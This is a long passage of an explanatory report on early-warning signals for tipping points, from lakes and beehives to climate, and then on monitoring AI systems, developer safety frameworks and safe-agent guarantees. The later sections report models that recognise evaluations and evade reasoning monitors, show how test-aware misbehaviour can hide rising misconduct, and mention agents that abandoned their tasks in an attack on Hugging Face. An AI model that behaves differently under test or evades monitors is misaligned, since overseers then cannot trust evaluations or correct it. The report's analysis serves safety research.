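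| Record | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: likelihood | Detection at 5% false alarms: variance | Detection at 5% false alarms: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 81% | 35% | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 93% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

For the ice core, variance did slightly worse than an alarm that ignores the data and sounds at random in nine cases out of ten. The conditions were favourable because the artificial records followed the theory behind the indicator. Stable systems often produced strong trends by chance, and in one such simulation the autocorrelation rose with a tau of 0.7.

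The likelihood method was much better on the ice core, though not on the simulated population at 90% detection. Its perfect score means 121 points are enough to tell these two models apart, but the real climate may follow neither.

Boettiger and Hastings also criticise the custom of fixing the false alarm rate at 5% and accepting whatever detection rate results. This practice treats a false alarm as worse than a miss, which is dangerous if the miss is a catastrophe. But the rarer transitions are, the more false alarms a higher rate produces for each transition detected.

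### When transitions are rare

If 50 of 1,000 systems are about to tip, the base rate is 5%. An indicator that detects 90% of transitions and has a false alarm rate of 50%, about what variance achieved on the simulated population, would sound an alarm for 45 of those 50 systems and for 475 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 520 alarms, or about 9%, would be correct.

The alarm still raises the estimated risk from 5% to 9%. An alarm multiplies the odds of a transition by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, a ratio of 1.8 here. The same alarm would be right 64% of the time if half of all the systems were about to tip, and 0.9% of the time if one in 200 were.

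Of the 480 systems without an alarm, five tip, so the absence of an alarm lowers the estimated risk from 5% to about 1%, provided that the indicator catches 90% of transitions of each kind.

A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct. If the threshold for variance were set to give a 5% false alarm rate, about 21% of alarms on the simulated population would be correct, but the indicator would miss three out of four transitions. Whether a 9% or a 21% chance justifies a response depends on what the response costs. Treating a beehive for mites may be worthwhile at 9%, while closing a fishery may not be.

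The calculation needs a base rate. Researchers can estimate one for lakes of a certain type by counting how often they turn murky, but nobody has one for a system that exists only once, such as an Atlantic current.

### Records chosen because they ended in collapse

In 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed a conviction that had relied on a mathematics instructor's calculation. The instructor had put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The prosecution had treated this as the chance that the accused was innocent, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Among 12 million innocent people, about one would match by coincidence, so a match alone could not establish guilt.

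Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found a similar error in tests of warning signals on historical data. A stable system very rarely collapses by chance, but a researcher who searches the past for collapses will pick out those rare cases and may then assume that something was slowly pushing each system towards a threshold.

They simulated populations that died out if they fell below a critical size. Conditions never changed, so no population was approaching a bifurcation. They then selected 266 populations that had collapsed by chance and analysed the data from before each collapse, stopping while the population was still above the critical size. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these records than in the simulations as a whole, so anyone who had only the 266 records would have concluded that the indicators worked.

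Boettiger and Hastings argue that the collapse of all 266 populations does not show that the indicators worked. At the time of the warning, they say, a collapse was still unlikely because a strong pull towards the stable state remained. Many populations that drifted just as far would have recovered. These would have triggered the same warning, but they do not appear in a collection of historical collapses.

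Cutting the records off earlier would remove the bias only if researchers knew where the final excursion began. To find that point, they would need to know the system's resting point, which is expected to move if a bifurcation is near. The likelihood method found no false trend in any of the 266 records, although Boettiger and Hastings do not consider it immune to the problem.

This objection applies to Dakos and colleagues' analysis of eight past climate shifts, because every record they used ended in a shift. The yeast experiment avoids the problem because the researchers measured whole groups of populations under each condition, not only the ones that died.

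### Slower recovery with no threshold ahead

False alarms are not always due to chance. A system can really be recovering more slowly even though no tipping point lies ahead. A small change to the fold model illustrates this:

dx/dt = r − 0.1x − x³

As r falls from 1 to −1, the stable state moves from about 0.97 to −0.97, fastest around r = 0. The recovery rate drops from 2.9 at r = 1 to 0.1 at r = 0, and with small shocks of constant strength the variance rises 29-fold. But each value of r has only one stable state, and raising r again brings x back along the same path. The stable state is Lipschitz continuous in r because its slope never exceeds 10.

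The slowing does not mean that the change will be irreversible. According to Wagner and Eisenman (2015), in *False alarms*, Kéfi and colleagues argued in 2013 that rising autocorrelation can signal an acceleration. Their own example, Arctic sea ice, shows that autocorrelation can rise even without an acceleration.

Their climate model represents an idealised planet covered by ocean, with sea ice near the poles and random weather. In 1,000 simulations of gradual warming, the September ice area shrank steadily to zero, without a bifurcation or a faster final decline. Autocorrelation nevertheless rose markedly as the ice disappeared, while variance fell.

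The cause was a change in how much heat it takes to alter the surface temperature, which can slow a system's recovery without making it less stable. In a simplified version of the model, a disturbance fades over about one year with ice and about five years with open water. The autocorrelation between one year and the next is therefore exp(−1), or 0.37, with ice and exp(−1/5), or 0.82, without it. Open water also responds less to each burst of weather, which reduces the variance to a fifth.

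Wagner and Eisenman also describe a model of a cooling planet in which both indicators rise and nothing tips. Trusting the indicators only when they rise together, which the previous case seems to support, would therefore still give a false alarm here. A warm planet sheds extra heat more easily than a cold one, because the radiation it emits grows with the fourth power of its temperature. As the planet cools, this stabilising effect weakens in proportion to the cube of the temperature. Cooling from 290 to 250 kelvin would make recovery about 36% slower and raise the variance by 56%, but the model has no bifurcation at any temperature above absolute zero.

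The same indicators can also precede a real tipping point. When Wagner and Eisenman cooled their full model instead of warming it, variance and autocorrelation both rose before ice abruptly covered the whole planet. An observer who saw only the two rising curves could not tell this case from the harmless one. The choice of measurement also mattered. Under warming, both indicators fell for ice volume, but autocorrelation rose for ice area.

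### Ten beehives

In northern Italy in 2018, researchers recorded the temperature inside ten honeybee hives every 20 minutes. Five of the colonies had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35°C in summer, so Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues used these records to test whether the usual indicators could predict which colonies would die, in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026).

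In three mathematical models of a bee colony, rising mortality among foraging bees leads to a bifurcation at which the colony shrinks to nothing, and recovery slows beforehand, as the theory predicts. But in simulations, this slowing became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, and mites can destroy a colony within one or two years. With a single year of data, no sampling rate produced a lasting significant signal.

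Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the real hives that later collapsed, but they also rose in hives that survived. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, for which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

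A falling average temperature was the best indicator and the simplest, and it needs no theory of tipping points. But Proverbio and colleagues' results show that it would have helped little. They chose the alarm threshold afterwards to suit these ten hives, and required the signal to last at least five days. With the 20-minute readings, the alarm went off in every hive, at a median date of 20 September for the colonies that collapsed and 23 September for those that survived. With daily averages, it went off in all five surviving colonies but in only three of the five that collapsed.

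The season probably explains much of this, since healthy hives also cool in autumn. Temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength, and in some hives it stayed steady while the bee population fell. Proverbio and colleagues caution that ten colonies are too few for precise estimates, but say that even an unreliable alert could be useful if it came a month early and led to preventive action.

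### Dating a collapse in the Atlantic

Nobody yet knows whether the warnings about the Atlantic overturning circulation are false. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen inferred a loss of stability from sea surface temperature records and used it to estimate when the circulation would collapse. Such a date is an extrapolation, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how sensitive it can be.

In the fold model, the square of the recovery rate falls in proportion to r. Suppose r has been falling steadily, and the recovery rate has dropped from 2 to 1.5 in a century. Its square has then dropped from 4 to 2.25 and will reach zero in about 130 years. The estimate becomes 73 years if the present rate is really 1.3, and 260 years if it is 1.7. It also depends on the type of bifurcation. Lohmann describes simple ocean models in which the recovery rate itself, not its square, falls in a straight line. In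 those models, a drop from 2 to 1.5 in a century would give an estimate of 300 years.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted a complete model to the record, which avoids having to choose a window. Lohmann thinks this also hides the large uncertainty that comes from assuming a particular model and a particular course of change. The fold model holds only close to a bifurcation, and the question is whether the circulation is close to one.

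It is also unclear whether the signals in the data come from slowing. Researchers who searched a simulated collapse for regions and variables with rising variability found about as many with falling variability, including in parts of the ocean that plausibly matter to the circulation. Variance and autocorrelation often gave conflicting results. In real measurements of temperature and salinity, these indicators also rise in some places and fall close by. Anyone who searches enough places will find a rise somewhere, so a rise is weak evidence of slowing unless theory had identified that place beforehand.

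These objections do not make a collapse unlikely. Some current climate models simulate one within the next two centuries, and the feedback that could cause it is physically plausible. But the method cannot be checked against an earlier collapse under human-made warming, because there has not been one, and Lohmann considers the present evidence from warning signals highly uncertain.

### Lohmann's catch-22

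Lohmann argues that confirming a warning from critical slowing down requires the detailed model that the warning was meant to replace.

Even if analysis establishes that slower recovery caused a rising trend in the measurements, the observer still does not know what comes next, because slowing accompanies many kinds of transition. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, could lose all of its ice or only its northern or southern part, since simulations have found stable states of each kind. Predicting which loss will occur requires a detailed model of the ice sheet's possible states. If the analysis cannot establish that recovery has slowed, the observer can look for another signal, though each attempt weakens the statistical evidence, or check whether models produce the same signal.

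Researchers who start from a model face a similar difficulty. They can identify the quantity that slows down in a simulated collapse and look for it in real data, but they may find that nobody has measured it for long enough. Even if somebody has, the real system may tip along a different combination of variables from the simulated one. If many models agree on some signal before a collapse, researchers can use it whether or not slowing causes it, and a signal unrelated to slowing might work better.

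Lohmann calls this view purposely pessimistic and does not recommend abandoning the indicators. They can be one line of evidence when theory, models and measurements agree. People could also use them as a quick first check to decide where to build a detailed model. Alarms that are right 9% of the time may be good enough for that purpose, but not for announcing a collapse.

### Detectors that learn from examples

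Machine learning might separate real warnings from false ones better than variance does. In 2021, Bury and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise particular types of bifurcation. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues, 2023) notes that such methods do not cover every kind of tipping point and need training data from beyond the threshold. The trained detector EWSNet performed poorly on the nine lakes, which is another reason for caution.

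In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) trained a network to detect flickering, in which random shocks push a system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in one. The training data were 4,000 artificial records, half of them with flickering. The test included decoys designed to cause false alarms, in which the system stayed far from any threshold while the random shocks grew stronger for a time and then weakened. On six simulated systems absent from its training data, the network separated flickering from decoys far better than variance, which mostly did no better than chance.

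The evidence from real data is much more limited. The network detected flickering in three of five records, a sediment record of the drying of North-East Africa and the body temperatures of two dormice about to hibernate, but missed it in two other dormice. All five records contained flickering, so they could not be used to measure how often the network gives false alarms on real data. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues also interpolated the records to reach a standard length, and Boettiger and Hastings had warned that interpolation creates artificial autocorrelation.

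Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (2026) announced progress towards predicting irreversible shifts in climate and other systems. The method of Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues, most of whom work at Caltech, looks for broken laws of physics instead of slower recovery:

1. A neural network learns how the system behaves before any tipping point.
2. It forecasts the system's future.
3. A program measures how badly the forecast violates a known law, such as the conservation of mass.
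4. If the violation exceeds a threshold, the program predicts a tipping point at that future time.

The network has no training data from beyond the tipping point, so its forecasts go wrong there and tend to violate the law. The method therefore needs no examples of past collapses, and an approximate or partial law can be enough.

It also comes with a mathematical limit on false alarms. The researchers run the network on calibration data without a tipping point and set the threshold so that few forecasts exceed it. With n independent samples, the lowest false alarm rate they can guarantee is

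√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the chance that the guarantee itself fails. If δ is 0.1%, guaranteeing a rate of at most 7% takes about 780 samples, and a rate of at most 1% takes about 38,000. For one of the test systems, several thousand samples came from no more than five simulated runs. Samples from the same run are related to one another, so the real guarantee is probably weaker than the formula implies.

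In a simplified model of low clouds that break up as carbon dioxide rises, the method predicted the break-up nearly two and a half years ahead, with an error of about ten days. Autocorrelation did not rise before the break-up in any of the model's five variables, and variance rose in only one. The method also predicted when air flowing past a tilting wing would stop giving it enough lift, although its warnings tended to come too late when the wing tilted much faster.

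All of these tests used simulated data, and only one included a system with no tipping point. In that test, the wing tilted to 10 degrees and back without stalling, and two of the three networks correctly gave no warning at the strictest threshold. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues acknowledge that at any looser threshold, a false alarm is hard to avoid if the record is long enough. The guarantee applies to each check separately, so at a false alarm rate of 7%, 40 independent checks of a stable system would produce at least one false alarm about 95% of the time.

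The guarantee also covers only conditions like those in the calibration data. The method treats poor forecasts by the network as a sign of a tipping point, so a harmless but unfamiliar change could set off the alarm by making the forecasts worse.

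## Watching AI systems for an approaching irreversible threshold

Slowing-down signals work best when conditions change slowly, shocks are small, someone measures the right quantity, the record is long, and there are earlier transitions to calibrate on. A model in training, a group of AI agents and an institution that depends on AI meet these criteria to different degrees.

| Condition | Model in training | Group of agents | Institution |
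|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | Only if the developer stops to test | No, conduct can change within hours | No, AI changes faster than institutions recover |
| Measurable state | Every number in the network, but few are known to matter | Messages and actions, if someone records them | Partly, since lost skill shows only when the AI is off |
| Small shocks | Mostly, because the developer controls them | Not always, since one discovery can redirect hundreds of agents | No, there are elections, outages and recessions |
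| Long record | Many copies can replace it | Many events in a few days | A few years |
| Past transitions | Many in small models | Few outside simulations | Hardly any that involve AI |

A model in training looks like the most promising AI system to check for slower recovery from disturbances, because the developer can save it at any point and run many copies from there, much as Dai and colleagues studied dozens of yeast populations under the same conditions. But recovery slows when a stable state is losing its stability, and a model in training is usually still changing rather than in a stable state. Its hacking ability, for example, could rise steeply without any loss of stability, so the theory gives no reason to expect slowing beforehand.

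Ordinary training settings can also produce the signal when no threshold is near. Suppose a model has almost settled, and each training step corrects 10% of any deviation. The autocorrelation between successive steps is then 0.90. Developers usually reduce the size of the steps late in training. If each step corrects only 1%, autocorrelation rises to 0.99, while variance falls by about nine-tenths because each step also adds less noise. Wagner and Eisenman's simulated sea ice also showed rising autocorrelation and falling variance with no threshold ahead.

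For agents and institutions, the main obstacle is the length of the record needed. By Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula, detecting that recovery has slowed to half its original speed takes a record about 160 times as long as a disturbance originally took to halve. If a burst of cheating among agents normally halves in an hour, the record must cover almost a week of constant conditions. In July 2026, only about three days passed between the first use of the agents' message board and the attack on Hugging Face. An institution that normally gets over half of a disruption in a month would need 13 years of data under constant conditions, but developers release new models several times a year.

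Observers can measure the approach to a threshold more directly when a behavior spreads among agents by simple contagion. If 100 cheating agents lead 80 others to cheat, the reproduction number is 0.8. The threshold is 1, so observers can also tell how far away it is, which they cannot learn from slowing. The measurement requires records of which agent influenced which, and it does not locate the threshold for agents that cheat only after several others have.

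### A collapse said to give no warning

In *Entropy Collapse*, Truong and Truong (2025) argue that a large class of tipping points in AI can give no slowing-down signal. They study systems that reinforce their own most common choices. Their main AI example is a language model that developers repeatedly retrain on its own output. Such a model can lose variety until it produces only a few things.

In each round, the share P of an option changes to

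(1 − β) × P^α / (sum of P^α over all options) + β/N

where N is the number of options, α is the strength of the reinforcement, and β is the proportion of fresh material, spread evenly over the options. Full diversity, with every option equally common, is stable as long as (1 − β) × α is below 1. With 50 options and 0.3% fresh material, the threshold is at α = 1.003. Just past it, one option ends up with about 82% of the total.

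Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition. Truong and Truong claim that systems slow down only before second-order transitions, in which the state changes continuously. They count the fold as second-order, but a fold is abrupt, and the yeast populations slowed as they approached one. Whether a system slows down depends on whether its present state gradually loses stability, not on the size of the jump.

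Their stability proof implies slowing. Each round multiplies a small deviation from equal shares by (1 − β) × α, which reaches 1 at the threshold. The table follows from their formula, with β at 0.3% and small random shocks of constant strength.

| α | Autocorrelation between rounds | Rounds for a deviation to halve | Variance, relative to α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 6 | 4 |
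| 0.99 | 0.987 | 53 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 231 | 125 |

Truong and Truong say that variance and recovery time stay finite up to the threshold. That is true at every point before the threshold, but it is also true of the fold model, where both quantities still grow without limit as the system approaches the threshold.

The collapse is also less permanent than they suggest. At α = 1, the formula only mixes the present shares with a little fresh material, so even a collapsed system returns to full diversity. Getting halfway there takes 231 rounds, but lowering α by 0.3% is enough to start the recovery.

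A warning may still be useless in practice. The paper cites experiments in which language models lost diversity within five to nine rounds of retraining, which is too few to measure a halving time of 53 rounds. It estimates that some of those models were as much as 36% past the threshold from the start, so monitoring could not have shown them approaching it.

Truong and Truong also trained a tiny language model with a 50-item vocabulary on its own output, under 92 combinations of settings. The model collapsed at a threshold about 15% higher than predicted and showed hysteresis. They timed the collapse past the threshold but did not track variance or autocorrelation below it, so these runs do not test their claim about warnings.

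Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, measured a different kind of threshold in 80 image-recognition networks. If the connections in a network are too weak, a signal dies out as it passes from layer to layer, and if they are too strong, it keeps growing. More accurate networks tended to be closer to the critical point between these two cases, so an alarm for closeness to this threshold would go off for the best networks. Vock and Meisel link the damage from training on AI-generated data to a move away from the critical point, but they do not test whether any signal precedes a sudden change. Rao and colleagues looked for an internal signal before a change in a model's behavior and found no consistent one.

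### Disturbing a copy

An observer can push the system and time its recovery instead of waiting for random shocks. If the observer pushes x down by 0.5 in the fold model, about 17% of the push remains after one time unit at r = 1, and about 54% remains at r = 0.25. With the weak shocks used earlier (σ = 0.1), the observer could usually distinguish these two cases with a handful of such tests, whereas passive monitoring requires a window of about 56 time units.

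The same push tips the system at r = 0.04, where the balance point is only 0.4 below the stable state.

AI developers have an advantage here because they can deliberately disturb a copy of a model and measure how it recovers. For example, they could fine-tune the copy on a few bad examples, count how many good examples it takes to restore its conduct, and repeat the test on later versions. A rising count would suggest that good conduct is becoming less stable. Such counts can mislead, however. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, most of the quick recovery they first saw came from the length of the good answers.

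Researchers could plant one cheating agent in a group of agents and count how many others follow it. They would have to be sure that the group could not affect anything outside the test, since the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

A hospital has no copy to test on, but it can switch off its AI tools for a day and measure how long staff take to restore normal service. The drill has to be small enough not to harm patients. It also gives staff practice working without AI, which in Park and colleagues' model slows the loss of skill.

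### What developers do instead

Under their safety frameworks, the leading developers look for dangerous abilities rather than slower recovery. They decide in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards, then test whether their models are close to having them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls these abilities tripwires. One example is the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a biological weapon.

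Early tests, such as answering questions about biological weapons, were much easier than the dangerous task itself. A model that failed them was clearly far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Developers could then design cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires.

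A model that really cannot do a necessary part of the task cannot do the whole task, and this conclusion needs no assumption about smoothness. But it applies only to the model tested, so developers still have to decide how soon to test again and how much margin to leave.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold, and for tests after at most three months of improvements to a trained model. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer and extended the testing interval from three months to six. It also called for a full assessment whenever effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold.

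Anthropic says that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required models to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds unless stronger safeguards were in place.

The current version, in force since July 2026, has no numerical buffer and no interval based on computation. Anthropic instead promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to keep the risks of its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors do, arguing that if careful developers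 paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to leave promises in place that the company would not keep.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for the automation of AI research in both April and July 2026, and describes it as difficult to put into practice. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice the fastest pace it sustained without much help from AI. A pace counts as sustained only if it lasts at least three generations of models, so establishing a reliable baseline takes years.

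Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models often enough to have warning before they reached a critical level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does this with "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that could reach a critical level before its next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds to preserve its "safety buffer", but the framework does not specify how large the buffer is.

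In its first safety framework, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached an alert level before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add other protections such as more precise tests. The current framework requires safeguards against misuse before a model's external release, but not before further development. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

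OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the tests that raised the possibility of Critical capability in Astra took place over just a few days.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and began to revise its framework. Most of that framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

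### The distance between two tests

Any fixed schedule of tests relies on an assumption about smoothness. If a dangerous ability grows by at most L per month and the tests are D months apart, it can grow by at most L × D between two tests. An alarm set L × D below the dangerous level will always go off in time, but nobody can work out how large that margin has to be without knowing L.

Suppose a developer measures capability by the length of hacking task a model can complete, tests every six months, and sets the alarm at half the dangerous level. If the task length doubles every eight months, as the AI Security Institute first estimated, it grows about 1.7-fold between tests, so the alarm goes off in time. At the institute's later estimate of 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold, and a model just below the alarm at one test could pass the dangerous level before the next. With tests every three months,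 growth would be only about 1.6-fold, which is again less than the twofold gap between the alarm and the dangerous level.

Past tests give only a minimum for L. If a score rose by 3, 5 and 4 points over three intervals, L is at least 5 points per interval, but these scores don't rule out a rise of 50 in the next. Large rises do happen, as when one OpenAI model never solved the institute's hardest simulated network and the next solved it every time. Google's plan to adjust its buffer when progress speeds up is sensible, but it helps only if the acceleration can be detected before the threshold is reached.

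OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to document their case for safety before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that these cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". In this report's terms, nobody has a reliable L for the step from one capability level to the next.

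Constant monitoring makes D much shorter. In the runs it monitors, OpenAI now applies detectors to the model's internal activity for every piece of text the model generates. The detectors pass possible problems to more thorough automated checks. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it covers.

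Monitoring with an hour's delay could have made a large difference in July 2026, when the agents' message board operated for days, but it would not help with a harm that takes seconds, such as leaking a password. Monitoring also has to cover the right systems, and OpenAI acknowledges that before the attack it did not monitor all training and other runs in which models used tools.

### Models that recognize a test

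Unlike a lake, an AI model may behave differently when someone is measuring it. Anthropic warns that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. Google tracks stealth and situational awareness as a separate capability, and OpenAI lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as a research topic.

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

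If models can detect when they are being tested, measured misconduct can fall while actual misconduct rises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, detects 95% of tests, and behaves well whenever it detects one. Testers will see misconduct in 0.5% of their tests. If its successor misbehaves in 20% of real cases but detects 99% of tests, they will see it in only 0.2%. Actual misconduct has doubled, but the measured rate has fallen by more than half. Running more tests would make the measured rate more precise without bringing it closer to the actual rate.

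The problem resembles the missing folder in Gupta's case. A test and a real task may look identical to the developer but different to the model, and the developer has no measure of how far apart they are. Good conduct in tests then supports no conclusion about conduct elsewhere, whatever the value of L. Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem, as long as the model cannot evade the monitor.

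In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the methods would give a similar result whether the risk was low or high, a reassuring result is weak evidence. Safety that depends mostly on limited ability also may not last as models improve.

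OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that METR and three other outside organizations will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. This access could show whether monitors catch problems in real use, which tests on a finished model cannot show.

### Will smaller failures come first?

A warning shot is a failure serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Kulveit expects weak systems to attempt deception clumsily before stronger systems succeed at it. The way AI is currently built gives some support to this view. Developers replace models often, so a model that expects retraining to change its aims might act before it can succeed. A model that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others might also misjudge its chances of success.

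Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, doubt that early signs will help. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers with OceanGate, a company that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan.

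OceanGate fitted the carbon-fiber hull of its Titan submersible with sensors to detect damage. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors then recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Several more deep dives went well. In June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

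Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that warning signs are of little use without a theory of which readings are dangerous and how to respond to them. They think AI developers have no such theory, and that an optimist can always find an excuse to dismiss a worrying sign. The successful dives after the bang fit this view, because they made a real warning look like a false alarm.

The Titan case also shows the value of deciding in advance when to stop. The sensors detected the damage 11 months before the implosion. A rule against diving after any permanent change in strain would have saved the passengers, even if nobody fully understood the hull. But a rule this strict only works if people accept stops that may prove unnecessary, and most of the stops might be, because real thresholds are rare.

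If Anyone Builds It also says that AI companies have not meaningfully reacted to the warning signs so far. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is some evidence against this, since the company paused training and accepted what it calls great cost and delays to its research. But the main pause lasted two weeks, and Axios reports that OpenAI did not present the new measures simply as a reaction to the attack.

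The dispute depends largely on whether a system capable of irreversible harm would first fail where people could see it. The July attack revealed weak isolation and agents that were willing to abandon their assigned tasks, but not how close any system was to causing irreversible harm. Some harms, such as those from a mistaken command or a cheating habit that spreads among agents, require no concealment, and smaller versions have already appeared. But if a harm depends on deceiving the people in charge, a more capable system has a reason to avoid small failures that would expose it.

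## Guarantees and decision rules that do not need smooth risk

No agent can solve the "Heaven or Hell" problem by trial and error alone, so every safety guarantee needs a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three groups: all errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or someone can help it. Their own agent needs smoothness to apply a mentor's answers to new situations. Other guarantees allow risk to change abruptly, but they need more knowledge, a better mentor or a weaker agent.

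### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give the agent a long list of world-models. Each model predicts what will follow any sequence of actions, and the agent adjusts the models' probabilities as evidence comes in. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability passes a set level, β, such as 95%.
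2. It rates every plan by the reward the plan would bring in the worst of those models.
3. It follows the plan with the best rating. If a mentor might do much better, or if every plan has a rating of zero, it lets the mentor act.

The safety proof uses a hypothetical model for each possible disaster. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a load of more than 14.2 tonnes on a certain bridge. One model on the list matches the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough to include this model, any plan that causes E is rated zero, and the agent chooses another plan or lets the mentor act.

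The proof works however suddenly the risk rises at 14.2 tonnes, even if nobody knows the limit exists. The chance that the agent is the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the gloomy model's probability divided by the true model's. If w is 1% and c is 0.001, keeping this bound to 1% requires a β of 99.99999%.

The theorem requires the true world to be on the list. A list of all computable worlds would make that a safe assumption, but no real computer could then work out the probabilities. The agent's own record of actions and observations must also be enough to determine whether E has happened, so the theorem does not cover a limit that depends on hidden corrosion. It also does not rule out the mentor causing E.

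### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result more simply. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −L is possible, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its forecast of future reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes the next step. With L = 1,999, a 0.1% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger the mentor.

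The agent will never cause an event E before a mentor does, provided that L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise E and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L, so a threshold that takes ten more binary digits to specify requires an L about 1,000 times as large. L can be smaller if mentors keep a margin below the threshold. If the limit is 14.1873 tonnes and no mentor ever goes above 14, the agent only needs to avoid loads above 14 tonnes, a rule that takes fewer bits to specify.

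A larger L also weakens the bound on how far the agent falls short of its best mentor. Whatever the value of L, the agent also hands over control at random to learn from its mentors. After a million steps, it does so with a probability of 1% per step. If it discounts each future step by 1%, the mentor then keeps control for about 230 steps. Mentors therefore still take about 70% of the steps at that stage and about a quarter after a billion steps.

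Ebtekar and Cohen list other limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly as defined, and the agent avoids harmless new actions along with harmful ones. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

A hidden threshold is a problem mainly because the mentors must never cross it themselves. They take over when something unprecedented is about to happen, which is when they are least likely to know where the threshold is. They also inherit whatever situation the agent has created, which may leave them no safe action.

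### A policy already known to be safe

Some algorithms start from a policy known to be safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2021) studies an agent that collects rewards over many episodes and must keep its expected cost per episode below a limit. The agent follows the safe policy until it has enough data, then tries other policies only if a pessimistic estimate of their cost is within the limit. The designer can make the probability of ever using a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit as close to zero as they like.

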